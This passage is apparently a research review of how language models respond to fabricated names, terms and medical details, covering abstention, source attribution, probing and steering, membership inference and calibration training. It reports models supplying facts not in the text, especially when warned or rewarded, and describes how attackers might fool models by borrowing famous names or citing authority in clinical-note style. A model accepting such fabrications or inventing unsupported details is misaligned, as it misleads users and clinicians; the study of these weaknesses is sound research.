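Models treated rare items much like invented ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of item, abstention rates for rare and invented items correlated at 0.755, compared with 0.322 for common and invented items. This fits the Bielik study, in which internal activity barely distinguished obscure athletes from invented ones. When abstaining, a model should therefore say "I have no information about that festival" rather than "that festival does not exist", which is false if the festival is real but obscure.

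The researchers have a similar problem, because something real can have a name that doesn't appear in Dolma. Dolma's text ends in 2023, so a festival founded in 2024 could wrongly count as invented. The search also matches only exact wording, so it would miss a real event that Dolma mentions only in another language or with the words in a different order.

Other items make sense even if nobody has used the phrase before. PhantomBench includes "levamisole dermatitis", and levamisole is a drug that can cause skin reactions. If a model explains the phrase as skin inflammation caused by levamisole, its answer is close to a doctor's interpretation, but it may count as a hallucination if it expresses no doubt. Another item, "Bundesvision Song Contest Twin Peaks", contains the name of a real German song contest, so part of an answer about it could be true. The rates for questions about meaning are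 therefore probably somewhat too high.

Research on familiarity is concerned with whether a model encountered a name in training, not whether the thing it names exists. Jung and Gonen included OLMo 7B in the comparison with real items because its developers trained it on Dolma. An item missing from Dolma is also missing from the text OLMo was first trained on, which nobody can say with confidence of the other models.

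### Invented people in newer models

PhantomBench leaves out people's names, and its six main models are small and no longer new. For *When the Text Is Silent*, Wenchang Wang and Yue Song tested three more recent commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna) in October 2026 on the names of 995 people with widely read Wikipedia articles.

Each public figure had up to four matched names. One kept the first name, another kept the surname, and a third differed from the original by a single edit. The fourth was a synthetic name, unrelated to the original but suited to the same region and gender. Wang and Song showed the models each name by itself, asked whether they recognised a specific real person, and told them not to guess.

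| Names | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures recognised | 92.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Same first name, claimed as known | 4.0% | 18.5% | 13.8% |
| Same surname, claimed as known | 3.3% | 11.0% | 9.3% |
| Synthetic name, claimed as known | 5.1% | 19.9% | 14.5% |
| Near miss, linked to the public figure | 66.0% | 95.3% | 79.2% |

Gemini claimed to recognise a fifth of the synthetic names and GPT about a seventh. Some of these claims may be correct, because a synthetic name could still belong to a minor politician or athlete about whom the model learned something. The researchers removed only the names of well-documented people, defined as those whose Wikidata entry links to at least ten Wikimedia pages. High figures in the last row are mostly a good sign, because they mean the model detected the resemblance to the real name.

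Wang and Song then tested whether recognising a name changes how a model reads a text. They put the names into short descriptions of ordinary people and asked the models to record each person's occupation, age bracket and country, but only if the text stated or clearly implied them. When the text contradicted the facts about the public figure who shared the name, no model answered with those facts.

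When the text did not mention a person's occupation, age bracket or country, Claude and Gemini correctly recorded that they could not determine it, but GPT sometimes filled the gap with knowledge from its training. After reading only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden, GPT recorded her occupation as entertainment. It supplied the public figure's occupation in 17.0% of cases, age bracket in 14.9% and country in 6.8%, but never did so for a synthetic name.

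Of GPT's 359 unsupported answers about public figures' names, 354 were true of the famous person. A fact-checker would approve nearly all of them, even though the text could be about a different Sheryl Crow. For occupation, the effect was 30.7 percentage points for people with steady attention through the year and 7.3 for those whose readership spiked in a single month.

An attacker could try to exploit this by borrowing a famous name. In a simulated job screening, the researchers gave the models notes that mentioned only an applicant's hobbies, then asked for a leadership rating from 1 to 10. A famous name raised Gemini's average rating of 1.08 by 0.28 points and GPT's average of 4.70 by 0.22. Claude gave almost every applicant a 5. The Gemini result held up on 695 public figures the researchers set aside to check their findings, but the GPT result was no longer reliable after correction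 for the number of tests.

An irrelevant sentence saying that the applicant had once briefly met a celebrity at an airport also changed GPT's rating. It raised the rating by 0.19 points when the note was otherwise sparse, and lowered it by 0.25 when the note described the applicant's job, age and income. These changes are small on a ten-point scale, but they could matter where many applicants have similar ratings.

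Changing the instructions had larger effects on the first task. Warning GPT that inaccurate annotators would be removed from the project raised its rate of unsupported answers about occupation from 17.0 to 25.7 percentage points above the rate for synthetic names. Promising a bonus for each specific answer raised it to 29.3 points. The warning may have backfired because GPT was told to be accurate but not that answers had to come from the text. Claude and Gemini gave at most a negligible number of unsupported answers under either instruction.

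### Two safeguards and their costs

Wang and Song tested two ways to prevent these errors. The first was to remind the model that the person might only share a name with a public figure, and to tell it to record only what the text said. The second was to replace each name with a neutral placeholder, which is called name masking. Either method reduced GPT's unsupported answers about occupation, age and country to zero, and all three models remained at least 99% accurate when the text did state these facts.

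When the models recorded gender, which the texts could indicate through pronouns, the reminder lowered GPT's accuracy from 85.9% to 77.7%. This was partly because GPT declined to answer more often, with refusals rising from 8.0% to 11.2%. The reminder seems to have made the model rely less on evidence in the text as well as on what it had learned about the name.

Masking had the opposite effect and raised accuracy on gender to 100% for all three models. But a program has to find every name, and masking is useless if the task depends on who or what the name refers to. For example, someone who asks when the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival began can't get an answer if a filter has removed the festival's name.

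Wang and Song also compared each model's answers with and without masking, and used the masked answer when the two differed. This raised GPT's overall accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9% but required two queries for every text. Where that is too expensive to do routinely, the comparison could still be worthwhile as an occasional audit.

### One false detail in a medical case

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) inserted one invented medical detail into otherwise standard clinical cases. GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o.

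A single prompt designed to reduce the problem brought GPT-5's rate down to 7.67%, so the model could avoid most of these errors but did not do so by default. A check with real items, like Jung and Gonen's, is also needed, because a prompt that makes a model more likely to flag invented details could also make it flag a rare but genuine test result.

Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, tested five models on orthodontics. Forty-five of the questions contained an invented element. In 25 of these, it was a detail in a realistic clinical question, such as a non-existent type of brace in a list of real ones. In the other 20, it was the subject of the question.

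The models expressed no uncertainty in 175 of their 225 replies to these questions, or 78%. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed uncertainty in 42.2% of its replies, and Llama 3.3 70B in 8.9%. A program detected uncertainty by searching for 36 patterns of cautious wording, so these figures are a rough guide to how often the models accepted the fabrication. A reply that correctly rejected an invented brace without matching any of the patterns would count as showing no uncertainty.

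Allaf and Ozcan also counted replies that could lead a clinician to change a patient's treatment. These made up 26.7% of replies to questions with an invented element and 1.8% of replies to other questions. Most qualified because they described a clinical protocol that does not exist. The coding rules exaggerate the difference between the two rates, since a reply could count as describing a fabricated protocol only if the question contained something invented.

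The scoring rules also explain much of the difference between subjects. The rate was 70% for invented elements in questions about skull measurements and the mechanics of moving teeth, but zero in questions about cases and landmark studies. Most inventions in the first group were protocols, concepts or equations, which the researchers treated as dangerous. Those in the second were citations, people or trials, which they treated as obstacles to checking an answer, so a model could fully accept a fabricated trial and still score zero.

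### What makes a fabrication work?

None of these studies varies familiar parts, closeness to a real name, presupposed existence and professional format all at once, so any ranking of these four factors is rough. PhantomBench allows a comparison for familiar parts. Its examples from one medical source are single coined words, such as "Airsicol" and "Convulorrhea", while those from another combine real words, such as "myelopathy carcinomas". The table shows how often models gave a meaning for items from each source.

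| Model | Source with coined words | Source with combined real words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.2% | 46.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 86.9% |

Every model was more likely to explain the combinations, at an average rate of 47% against 22%. This fits the idea that models judge the parts of an item more readily than the whole, as GPT-4.1 seemed to do with recombined pairs. But real words also make it easier to work out a sensible meaning, and the sources may differ in other ways.

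In Wang and Song's test, names that shared a first name with one public figure drew slightly fewer claims of recognition than wholly synthetic names, and names that shared a surname drew fewer still. Perhaps the synthetic names sounded just as ordinary, so borrowing part of a celebrity's name added nothing.

Slightly altered names of famous people also had little effect. When a text left out the person's details, GPT supplied the public figure's facts in only about 1% of cases with an altered name, compared with up to 17% with the exact name. In the job screening, an altered name raised Gemini's leadership rating by 0.06 points. Models may detect the change because these names are very familiar, so a small edit to the name of an obscure person or drug could be harder to detect.

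Models are usually more likely to answer a question that presupposes something exists, but the kind of answer requested seems to matter too. "When did the Battle for Wagner happen?" presupposes the battle at least as strongly as "What is the Battle for Wagner?", yet models were less likely to answer questions about dates than questions about meaning. Jung and Gonen suggest that a date or place has to be specific, whereas many explanations of a meaning would sound plausible. Consistent with this, models also hallucinated more when asked about the origin of an invented term's name, its uses, or its relation to other ideas.

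Hiding the fabrication among real details made little difference in Allaf and Ozcan's test. Potentially harmful replies made up 24.8% of answers when the invented element was a passing detail and 29.0% when it was the subject. The comparison is not exact because the two sets contained different kinds of inventions.

The evidence on professional format comes mainly from a larger study by Omar and a partly different team, published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports that the researchers tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts, all containing health misinformation. They used social media conversations, 300 simulated patient cases, and real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) cites a note that advised a patient with bleeding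 from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.

Models accepted errors in the discharge notes more often than errors in the social media conversations, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). The format may not be the only reason. Health myths on social media often attract public corrections, which models can learn in training. No such corrections existed for the false recommendations that the researchers had just added to the hospital notes. Testing the same false claim in both formats would better isolate the effect of format.

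*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* also reports tests of wording in which misinformation was presented with common logical fallacies. Most of the fallacies made models less likely to accept the misinformation, but two made them more likely to accept it overall: appeals to authority, which support a claim by citing someone important, and slippery-slope arguments, which warn that one step will lead to a chain of bad consequences. Larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions.

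An attacker might therefore do better by citing a senior doctor or stating the falsehood in the dry style of a hospital note than by arguing for it emotionally. The inventor of bixonimania also relied on credentials.

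## Can a model tell what it learned in training from what it has just read?

Suppose a chatbot retrieves a page about the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival and answers that the festival began in 2009. A careful user would want to know whether the date came from the page, came from training or was made up. A model might be able to name the source when asked, carry a signal of the source in its internal activity, and use that signal when choosing an answer, but it can have some of these abilities without the others. Models name the source well in easy cases, and researchers can read a source signal from the network fairly accurately, but there is less evidence that models use it when they answer.

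### Telling its own words from the user's

The study that most closely follows the human experiments tests whether a model can distinguish its own words from the user's. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested six open models on pairs of related words taken from DRM lists. For half of the pairs, the model received both words, such as "pillow" and "dream", and had to copy the second. For the other half, it received only the first word and had to come up with the second itself, so given "pillow", it might write "sleep". The model then judged whether it had been given the second word or had produced it, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

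When the question came immediately, every model correctly claimed all of its own words, but the model could still see that it had received only one word, and a model that claimed every word as its own would also get a perfect score. Gemma 3 12B came close to this when the task ran over several messages, claiming all of its own words but correctly attributing only 47.9% of the supplied ones.

Some errors began with bad copying. When the whole task came in one message, Gemma 3 12B miscopied the word it was given in 63.2% of cases, which makes it unclear where the resulting word came from. But the model also made errors about words it had copied correctly. When the task was spread over several messages, it attributed only 53.5% of those words to the user.

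In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before they answered any questions about sources. Average accuracy was 47.6% for self-generated words and 66.4% for supplied words. In half of the runs, the models received feedback on whether each response was correct.

| Condition | Self-generated words | Supplied words | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
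| Feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |

The models did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Feedback changed which errors they made but not how many. Without feedback, they attributed 62% of their own words to the user. A chatbot with the same bias could invent a founding date early in a conversation and later treat it as something the user had said.

Llama 3.3 70B distinguished the two sources much better than the other models. Without feedback, its sensitivity (d′) was about 2.0 after ten pairs and 1.6 after twenty, while most of the others were close to 0. Feedback raised its sensitivity to 2.28 in the shorter version but made its confidence misleading, with an AUROC of 0.34 for separating correct judgements from incorrect ones, which is worse than guessing. Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell to −0.95 in the shorter version, which means that it could partly distinguish the two sources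 but tended to give them the wrong labels.

Across all six models, confidence after a delay hardly differed between correct and incorrect judgements. On a scale from 1 to 6, correct judgements received ratings 0.06 points higher than incorrect ones without feedback and 0.06 points lower with it. The ratings depended far more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right.

Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at their software's default, which makes the results harder to interpret. If a conversation exceeded that length, the model would have had to guess about words no longer in its context. Llama's good results after twenty pairs suggest that this was not a general problem, but it could have affected some models.

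The experiment also compares user text with model output, both of which were already in the conversation by the time of the test. A model could do this task perfectly and still be unable to tell whether it learned about a festival in training or from a retrieved page.

### Recognising another model's memory

Models can also confuse sources when the text names its owner. Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, studied systems in which one model reads another's key-value cache, an internal record of a text, instead of a written message. The cache holds the numbers that attention layers store for each token and use when processing later tokens.

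Xu gave two copies of the same model private cards about choosing a delivery service. The first copy's card listed fast delivery as the priority and mentioned a $6 surcharge on Thursdays, while the second copy's card listed reliability. Xu let the second copy read the first copy's cache alongside its own. The second copy gave the correct surcharge every time, which it could only have learned from its partner. But when asked which priority it had received at the start, it named its partner's in 49.3% of answers for Qwen3 4B and 49.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model ever made this mistake without access to the partner's cache.

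Xu also asked the models whether another participant's memory had entered their own. As a control, he sometimes inserted a copy of the model's own memory instead. When the inserted memory was given double weight, Qwen answered yes 96.1% of the time if the memory was its partner's and 93.9% if it was the copy. Without an insertion, it answered yes 1.1% of the time. Across both models and two ways of positioning the memory, the AUROC for distinguishing a partner's memory from a copy was between 0.52 and 0.57. The models could therefore detect, or at least respond to, an insertion, but they could barely tell whose memory it was.

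Few chatbots read each other's caches, and the result may not apply to retrieved pages, which arrive as text. When Xu sent the partner's reflections as a signed text message, neither model mistook the partner's priority for its own. Without the signature, Qwen made the mistake in 14.6% of answers, while Llama still never did. Clearly labeling separate text seems to help, at least in this simple task.

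### Reporting "context" or "knowledge"

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether models can distinguish training from context in *Context or Knowledge*, a separate study from their work on hybrid models. They gave four models a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?" The document could give the right answer, give a wrong one such as Tokyo, state a fact about another country, or contain no relevant fact. After each answer, they asked the model whether its source was "context" or "knowledge".

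The models usually replied as expected. If the document named Paris or Tokyo, they repeated that answer and reported "context". Otherwise, they answered "Paris" and reported "knowledge". For nearly every combination of model and document, at least 92% of runs followed this pattern. The exception was OLMo 3 7B with facts about other countries, where 81% to 82% of runs did, mainly because the model sometimes refused to answer.

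Afendulev and colleagues used only the runs that followed the pattern to investigate how the models produced their reports. After the answer but before the source question, they removed the document from the key-value cache or replaced it with another. This never changed a report, although the models could quote the replacement. The models were therefore not rereading the document to check whether it supported the answer.

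The researchers then took two runs in which the model had answered "Paris" to the same question, once with a supporting document and once without. They copied the cached numbers for the question and answer from one run into the other. Every report changed to match the copied numbers, even though the words were identical and the document stayed the same. The models must therefore have relied on a trace that earlier processing left in those numbers.

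This is more like consulting a record than like the guesswork of human source monitoring. But it is unclear whether the trace shows that the model used the document or only that the document contained the answer. When a model knows from training that Paris is the capital of France and also reads it in the document, nobody can say for certain which source produced the answer, so the high rate of expected reports does not measure accuracy.

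A single label can also be too coarse for a longer reply, which may mix supplied text with other material. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) gave nine models up to 50 short statements from a Wikipedia article and asked for a description of its subject. With 30 or more statements, about two thirds of the sentences in the replies followed from the supplied text. GPT-4o, for example, repeated that the Boeing 717 has two engines, then added that it can carry up to 117 passengers, which was not in the text. Tao and colleagues attribute such additions to knowledge from training, but some could be guesses. A chatbot that cites a retrieved page at the end of a paragraph may have taken only part of the paragraph from that page.

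### Reading the source from internal activity

Researchers can also try to identify the source without asking the model, by training a probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts something from a network's internal activity. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) trained probes on cases where the context contradicted what the model had learned.

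The researchers first asked each model for a fact without giving it a document, and treated its answer as parametric knowledge (what it had learned in training) whether or not it was true. They then repeated the question after a statement that contradicted that answer. After the statement that Goodreads is owned by Microsoft, Phi-1.5 still named Amazon, which counted as an answer from training. After the statement that Square made the Wii U's system software, Llama 3 8B named Square, which counted as an answer from the context. The researchers discarded answers that matched neither source.

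The probes had to predict the source from activity that occurred before the answer. Tighidet and colleagues trained them on some kinds of relation, such as ownership, and tested them on others, such as location. The best probe, for Pythia 1.4B, was correct 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As a control, they trained probes on the first token of the prompt, before the model had read the contradiction, and these did no better than chance.

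The control does not rule out every shortcut. Most of the models were more likely to keep their original answer when the subject appeared often in a large collection of training text. A probe could therefore do fairly well by detecting whether the subject is familiar, which the first token often contains too little of the name to show. Tighidet and colleagues also acknowledge that their finding is a correlation and applies only to conflicts. Their probe might detect how a model resolves a contradiction, which would not help when a fabricated page contradicts nothing the model learned in training.

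In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) avoided conflicts between the two sources by making only one available at a time. They chose names from Wikipedia passages and tested whether each model could produce them without the passage. If a model could produce a name, they removed it from the passage so that the model had to rely on training. If it could not, they left the name in. The model then completed a sentence that called for the name.

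Brink and colleagues' best probes scored 0.95 to 0.96 on macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for both sources and has a maximum of 1. Classifiers given only the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain some of the result but not most of it. One of the probes did better than Tighidet and colleagues' on contradictory prompts, scoring 0.77 to 0.81 against 0.64 to 0.76, although Brink and colleagues had trained it without contradictions.

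The probe could also have learned to detect whether the model knew a name, because every answer from training involved a known name and every answer from the context involved an unknown one. Further tests make it unlikely that the probe relies only on this shortcut. When the model knew a fact and the passage also contained it, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. When the passage was irrelevant, it attributed 92% to training, so it does not just detect whether a passage is present.

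Brink and colleagues lowered the probe's score more effectively with a decoy, an unrelated passage that contained the correct answer. For example, a question about France's capital might come with a page about Paris fashion. The score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe's score fell to 0.541, which is close to guessing. An answer can therefore look as if it came from the context because the right words appear there.

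All these methods assume that an answer comes from either the context or the model's knowledge. If a model invents a founding date for the Melbourne festival without a page to copy from, the date comes from neither a document nor anything the model learned about the festival. A probe with two labels would still have to assign one of them, and a model asked to answer "context" or "knowledge" would face the same limit. "Knowledge" seems the more likely answer, which would make a guess look like a memory. To test this, researchers could add questions about invented names and a third label for guesses.

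### A direction that controls reliance on context

If a model carries a signal about which source to follow, researchers might be able to change it. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal by giving models false statements such as "The capital of France is London". They told the model either to ignore the context, which made Paris the correct answer, or to use only the context, which made London correct. A model passed only if it answered correctly under both instructions.

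The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on this task and then searched for the layers that responded to the instruction. Copying the output of attention layers 12 to 16 from a prompt with one instruction to a prompt with the other was enough to switch the answer. They then looked for a single direction in the network's activity after layer 16 that could do the same.

If h is the list of numbers at that layer and u is a direction of length 1, then u·h measures how far h extends along u. Minder and colleagues changed only this part:

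h_new = h − (u·h)u + cu.

The formula replaces the existing amount of u in h with a chosen amount, c, and leaves the rest of h unchanged. For example, if h is (3, 4), u is (1, 0) and c is −6, the result is (−6, 4). To find u, they searched for the direction along which swapping values between two prompts was most likely to produce the other prompt's answer.

Minder and colleagues then removed the instruction and set c themselves. A value of 6 made the model follow the context, and −6 made it follow its training. The trained model passed 83% of the tests this way, compared with 95% with a written instruction. The same direction worked in the ordinary chat version of Llama, which passed 73% without training on the task. The base model passed none without examples of the task but did well with them. They found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

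The success in untrained versions suggests that the direction already existed and that training taught the model to use it. Models that were better at the task also separated the two instructions more clearly along this direction (correlation 0.908).

A control like this is useful when someone knows which source to trust, but it does not help a model decide whether a page is true. If a page says that France's capital is London, turning the control towards training should lead a model that knows the capital to answer Paris. But the model has learned no date for an invented festival, so the same change might replace the page's false date with a different false one. Minder and colleagues did not test this case.

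### Does a model use the signal when it answers?

A direction that changes answers under strong steering may have little effect at ordinary values, as Che and Li found with the unknown-name feature. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) ran a similar check on the choice of source.

In one experiment, researchers kept a false claim fixed and varied how much authority the prompt gave it. One prompt might state that the grass is "definitely purple", while another might call the same claim an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5 7B followed claims 90% of the time when the prompt presented them as authoritative and 14% of the time when it presented them as doubtful. References to credible sources, evidence and consensus also mattered, but changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" shifted the rate by only about one percentage point.

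To find a direction for authority, Shih and colleagues used prompts in which the claim was true, so that context and training agreed. They subtracted the network's average activity for doubtful claims from its average for authoritative ones. They then turned to false claims and swapped values along this direction between matched prompts. If s is the direction, the change to a doubtful prompt was

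h_new = h_doubtful + (s·h_authoritative − s·h_doubtful)s.

This gives the doubtful prompt the authoritative prompt's original value. The researchers also made the opposite change and repeated the swaps at eight layers. If the model normally uses this direction, each prompt should produce answers more like its partner's.

They measured the effect by adding the shifts for the two kinds of prompt and dividing the sum by the original gap between the prompts. Suppose the model follows 90% of authoritative claims and 10% of doubtful ones. If swapping changes these rates to 60% and 40%, the result is (30 + 30) / 80, or 75%. But each rate has moved only 37.5% of the way to the other's original value. A complete exchange would score 200%, so halving the published figures makes them easier to interpret.

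| Model | Gap closure as published | Average shift, as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 30% | 15% |

Swapping along random directions had almost no effect. These results are good evidence that natural variation in the signal contributes to the model's choice of source, but other activity must account for most of the effect of authority. The evidence is weakest for OLMo, where swapping along one set of carefully matched control directions had nearly as large an effect.

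The directions were also partly specific to the kind of question. Shih and colleagues tested a direction learned from questions about colours on questions about what objects are made of. It closed 8.5% of the gap, compared with 57.4% for a direction learned from questions about materials. On the colour questions, the materials direction closed 21.4% and the colour direction 73.6%. Values from the colour questions did work well when the researchers inserted them along the materials direction. Authority therefore seems to have compatible values in the two tasks but lie along different directions.

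Researchers can read a signal from a model without establishing that the model uses it, as a test with facts about US states and countries shows. A direction learned from one set distinguished authoritative claims from doubtful ones in the other almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. But swapping values along that direction had almost no effect on which source the model followed; the largest effect at any layer was 0.038. Shih and colleagues changed only one layer at a time in this test, whereas the colour experiment changed eight, so the direction might have had more effect if they had swapped values at several layers.

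A probe can read a signal that has no effect on the rest of the network, because later layers may depend on different parts of the network's activity. For example, a network must represent the word "rumour" to process it, and a probe can use any trace of that word to identify a doubtful claim. Later layers may ignore that trace and respond to another.

Shih and colleagues tested authority, not Minder and colleagues' direction, so their result does not show whether models naturally use that direction. Some related evidence comes from Afendulev and colleagues, who found that the direction that changed their models' source reports also affected answers when applied during answering. When the instructions were to trust a document that gave the wrong answer, pushing towards training switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's. When the instructions were the opposite, pushing towards the document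 switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's.

However, these pushes were twice as large as the average natural difference, so they show only that the direction can affect the answer. There is stronger evidence that such directions affect a model's reports of where its answer came from. Copying only the natural values along them from one run to another changed at least 97.9% of these reports. So models may use a source signal more consistently to report where an answer came from than to choose the answer.

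### Why low surprise is weak evidence of training

Someone who cannot trust a model's report could try to work out whether a text was in its training data. This is called membership inference. The simplest method measures how surprising the text is to the model, on the assumption that text from training should be easier to predict. For a text of n tokens,

surprise = −(1/n) × sum of log₂ P(token, given the earlier tokens).

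The average surprise is 1 bit if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 2 bits if it gives every token 0.25.

Fluent new text can be easier to predict than odd text from training. A model might never have trained on the sentence "The festival screens short films from around the world", but it has trained on many like it, so the sentence's surprise might be only 1 bit. A strangely worded sentence from its training data might score 2 bits. Any threshold that accepted the second sentence as training data would also accept the first. A plausible fabrication can also be easy to predict, because its author makes it resemble ordinary text.

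*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) explains one improvement, which is to compare the model's surprise with that of a second model. If the second model's surprise is 1.1 bits for the ordinary sentence and 5 bits for the strange one, the first model's surprise is lower by 0.1 bits on the ordinary sentence and 3 bits on the strange one. The comparison now correctly makes the strange sentence look more like training data. But the second model must be similar to the first and must not have trained on the same text, and such a model is hard to find. Other methods use only the least predictable tokens, or compare a text with slightly altered versions of itself.

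Published results can make these methods look better than they are. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes tests in which the known training texts were older than the new ones. A classifier could separate the two sets without using the model, presumably from clues such as names and events that appear only in recent texts. When the two sets are comparable, the remaining signal for a single text is small.

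It is also unclear what should count as having trained on a text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a new text may share long passages with the training data, while a paraphrase of a training text may preserve its information but not its wording. For example, a model trained on a blog post about bixonimania might also assign high probability to a new summary of the post, even though it learned only the claim in training, not the summary.

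Orhan's models did much better at recognising sentences from training, but their task was easier because they only had to choose between two sentences soon after training on one of them. A page that appears once among trillions of tokens has a much weaker effect on a model.

Newer methods use more than the model's predictions. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) examines gradients, which indicate how the model's weights would have to change to make a text more predictable. It reports better results than competing methods, but the method is still less reliable on new datasets because texts differ in difficulty and in how often the model saw them.

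Testing many texts together is easier than testing one, because small differences add up. *Excess Separability* notes that this can reveal whether a whole dataset was in training even when no individual text gives a clear answer. Such a test could help a publisher with thousands of articles, but not someone checking a single festival name. Surprise is even less useful if the page is already in the context, since a name that has appeared once is easier for the model to predict the next time. If the developer has published the training data, it is better to search it for the name, as Jung and Gonen did with Dolma.

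## Which training and which checks make a model harder to fool?

Training can make a model refuse more questions about invented things, and checks run when the model answers can catch some of the fabrications it still accepts. Both usually mean the model gives fewer true answers about real things, and both work least well on errors that a model makes confidently every time. Almost all the evidence comes from fixed sets of questions, so it is a poor guide to how well a model would hold up against an attacker who keeps trying.

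### Keeping a model's judgement in step with its knowledge

Fu and colleagues took the most direct approach and trained a model's feeling of knowing, its yes-or-no judgement of whether it can answer a question.

They first traced where in the network this judgement forms. They corrupted the activity at the words naming the question's subject, then restored the original activity one layer at a time and measured how much of the yes-or-no judgement came back. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, the effect peaked at layer 20 or 21 for all six wordings they tried. Other Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, also peaked about two thirds of the way through. Earlier research with the same method had located stored facts about a third of the way through.

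This suggests that a model retrieves what it can about a subject and that later layers then estimate whether it is enough, although the location depends on the prompt and on which activity the researchers corrupt. It may also explain why teaching a model new facts can make this estimate less reliable. Fact training mainly changed the early and middle layers, so the late layers may have kept using the old standard. Ordinary training on new facts raised accuracy in all seven models tested but lowered the AUROC of the feeling of knowing in six. In the worst case, Qwen2.5 3B, the AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, barely better than chance.

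Fu and colleagues' repair has three stages. In the first, the model answers each training question 32 times. If an answer is wrong, they replace only the wrong words and train only on the replacement. For example, if the model writes that *Pride and Prejudice* is a nineteenth-century novel by Charlotte Brontë, they change the name to Jane Austen. This disturbs the model less than training on a whole new answer. They also save copies of the model during training.

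The second stage trains the judgement across all of these copies. For each copy and each question, the researchers check whether that copy answers correctly, then train a separate set of weights to predict the result. The penalty is

loss = −ln P(the correct yes or no for this copy).

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22 when the copy answers correctly and 1.61 when it does not. The correct label for the same question can be "no" for an early copy and "yes" for a later one, so the model gains little by memorising which questions are answerable and has to learn to judge its current state.

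In the third stage, the model writes some brief reasoning, gives a yes or no, and then either answers or explains why it can't. A correct answer earns 2 points and a wrong attempt at a question beyond the model's knowledge loses 2. Declining an answerable question loses 1, while a valid explanation for declining an unanswerable one earns 0.5. These numbers imply a threshold. If p is the chance that the model can answer, and smaller rewards for format and length are ignored, the two choices earn on average

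answering: 2p − 2(1 − p)
declining: −p + 0.5(1 − p).

Answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the chance of success is 5/11, so the reward favours answering above about 45%. That threshold is reasonable for a quiz but low for medicine. Raising it to 80% would require increasing the penalty for a wrong attempt from 2 to 11.5.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 trivia questions that the researchers kept out of training. An illusion here is a "yes" to a question that the model then got wrong.

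| Training | Correct answers | AUROC of the judgement | Illusions, as a share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68.3% |
| Ordinary fact training | 54.6% | 0.519 | nearly all |
| First stage | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60.1% |
| First and second stages | 69.9% | 0.770 | 47.8% |
| All three stages | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43.2% |

The second stage produced most of the improvement. The damage from ordinary training may be smaller than it looks, because three more runs with slightly different settings averaged 0.627. Repeat runs of the new method stayed close to the figures in the table.

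The method has an advantage only when a model is learning new facts. EliCal, an existing way to train confidence, reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the original model with no new facts, although its answers became less accurate. Fu and colleagues also taught the model three batches of facts in turn. When they trained its judgement only once, the AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754 and illusions rose from 45.5% to 75.2%. When they retrained it after each batch, the AUROC stayed at about 0.80 and illusions fell to 19.5%. A developer who keeps updating a model therefore needs to keep updating its judgement too.

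A better ranking did not always make the model more cautious. On SelfAware, a test that includes unanswerable questions, the full method raised the AUROC from 0.768 to 0.810. But the original model gave a "no" for 89.8% of the questions it got wrong, and the trained model did so for only 70.1%. The trained model also gave a "yes" for 76.5% of the questions it got right, up from 38.8%. A stricter threshold might restore the caution, but in a test on another model the third stage pushed nearly all the scores to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold would change few answers.

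Fu and colleagues did not test the method against attackers. But they found that false sentences related to a question raised the trained score, so such sentences would be an obvious first thing for an attacker to try.

### Training a model to refuse

A simpler method is to find questions that a model gets wrong and train it to answer them with "I don't know". The best-known version is R-Tuning, from 2024, which *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes and builds on. CRaFT, a successor from 2025, deals with the conflict between learning to answer and learning to refuse. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) combines this kind of training with training to refuse harmful requests. Models kept their general ability and their knowledge when they learned to admit ignorance first, but lost much of both when they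 learned to refuse harmful requests first.

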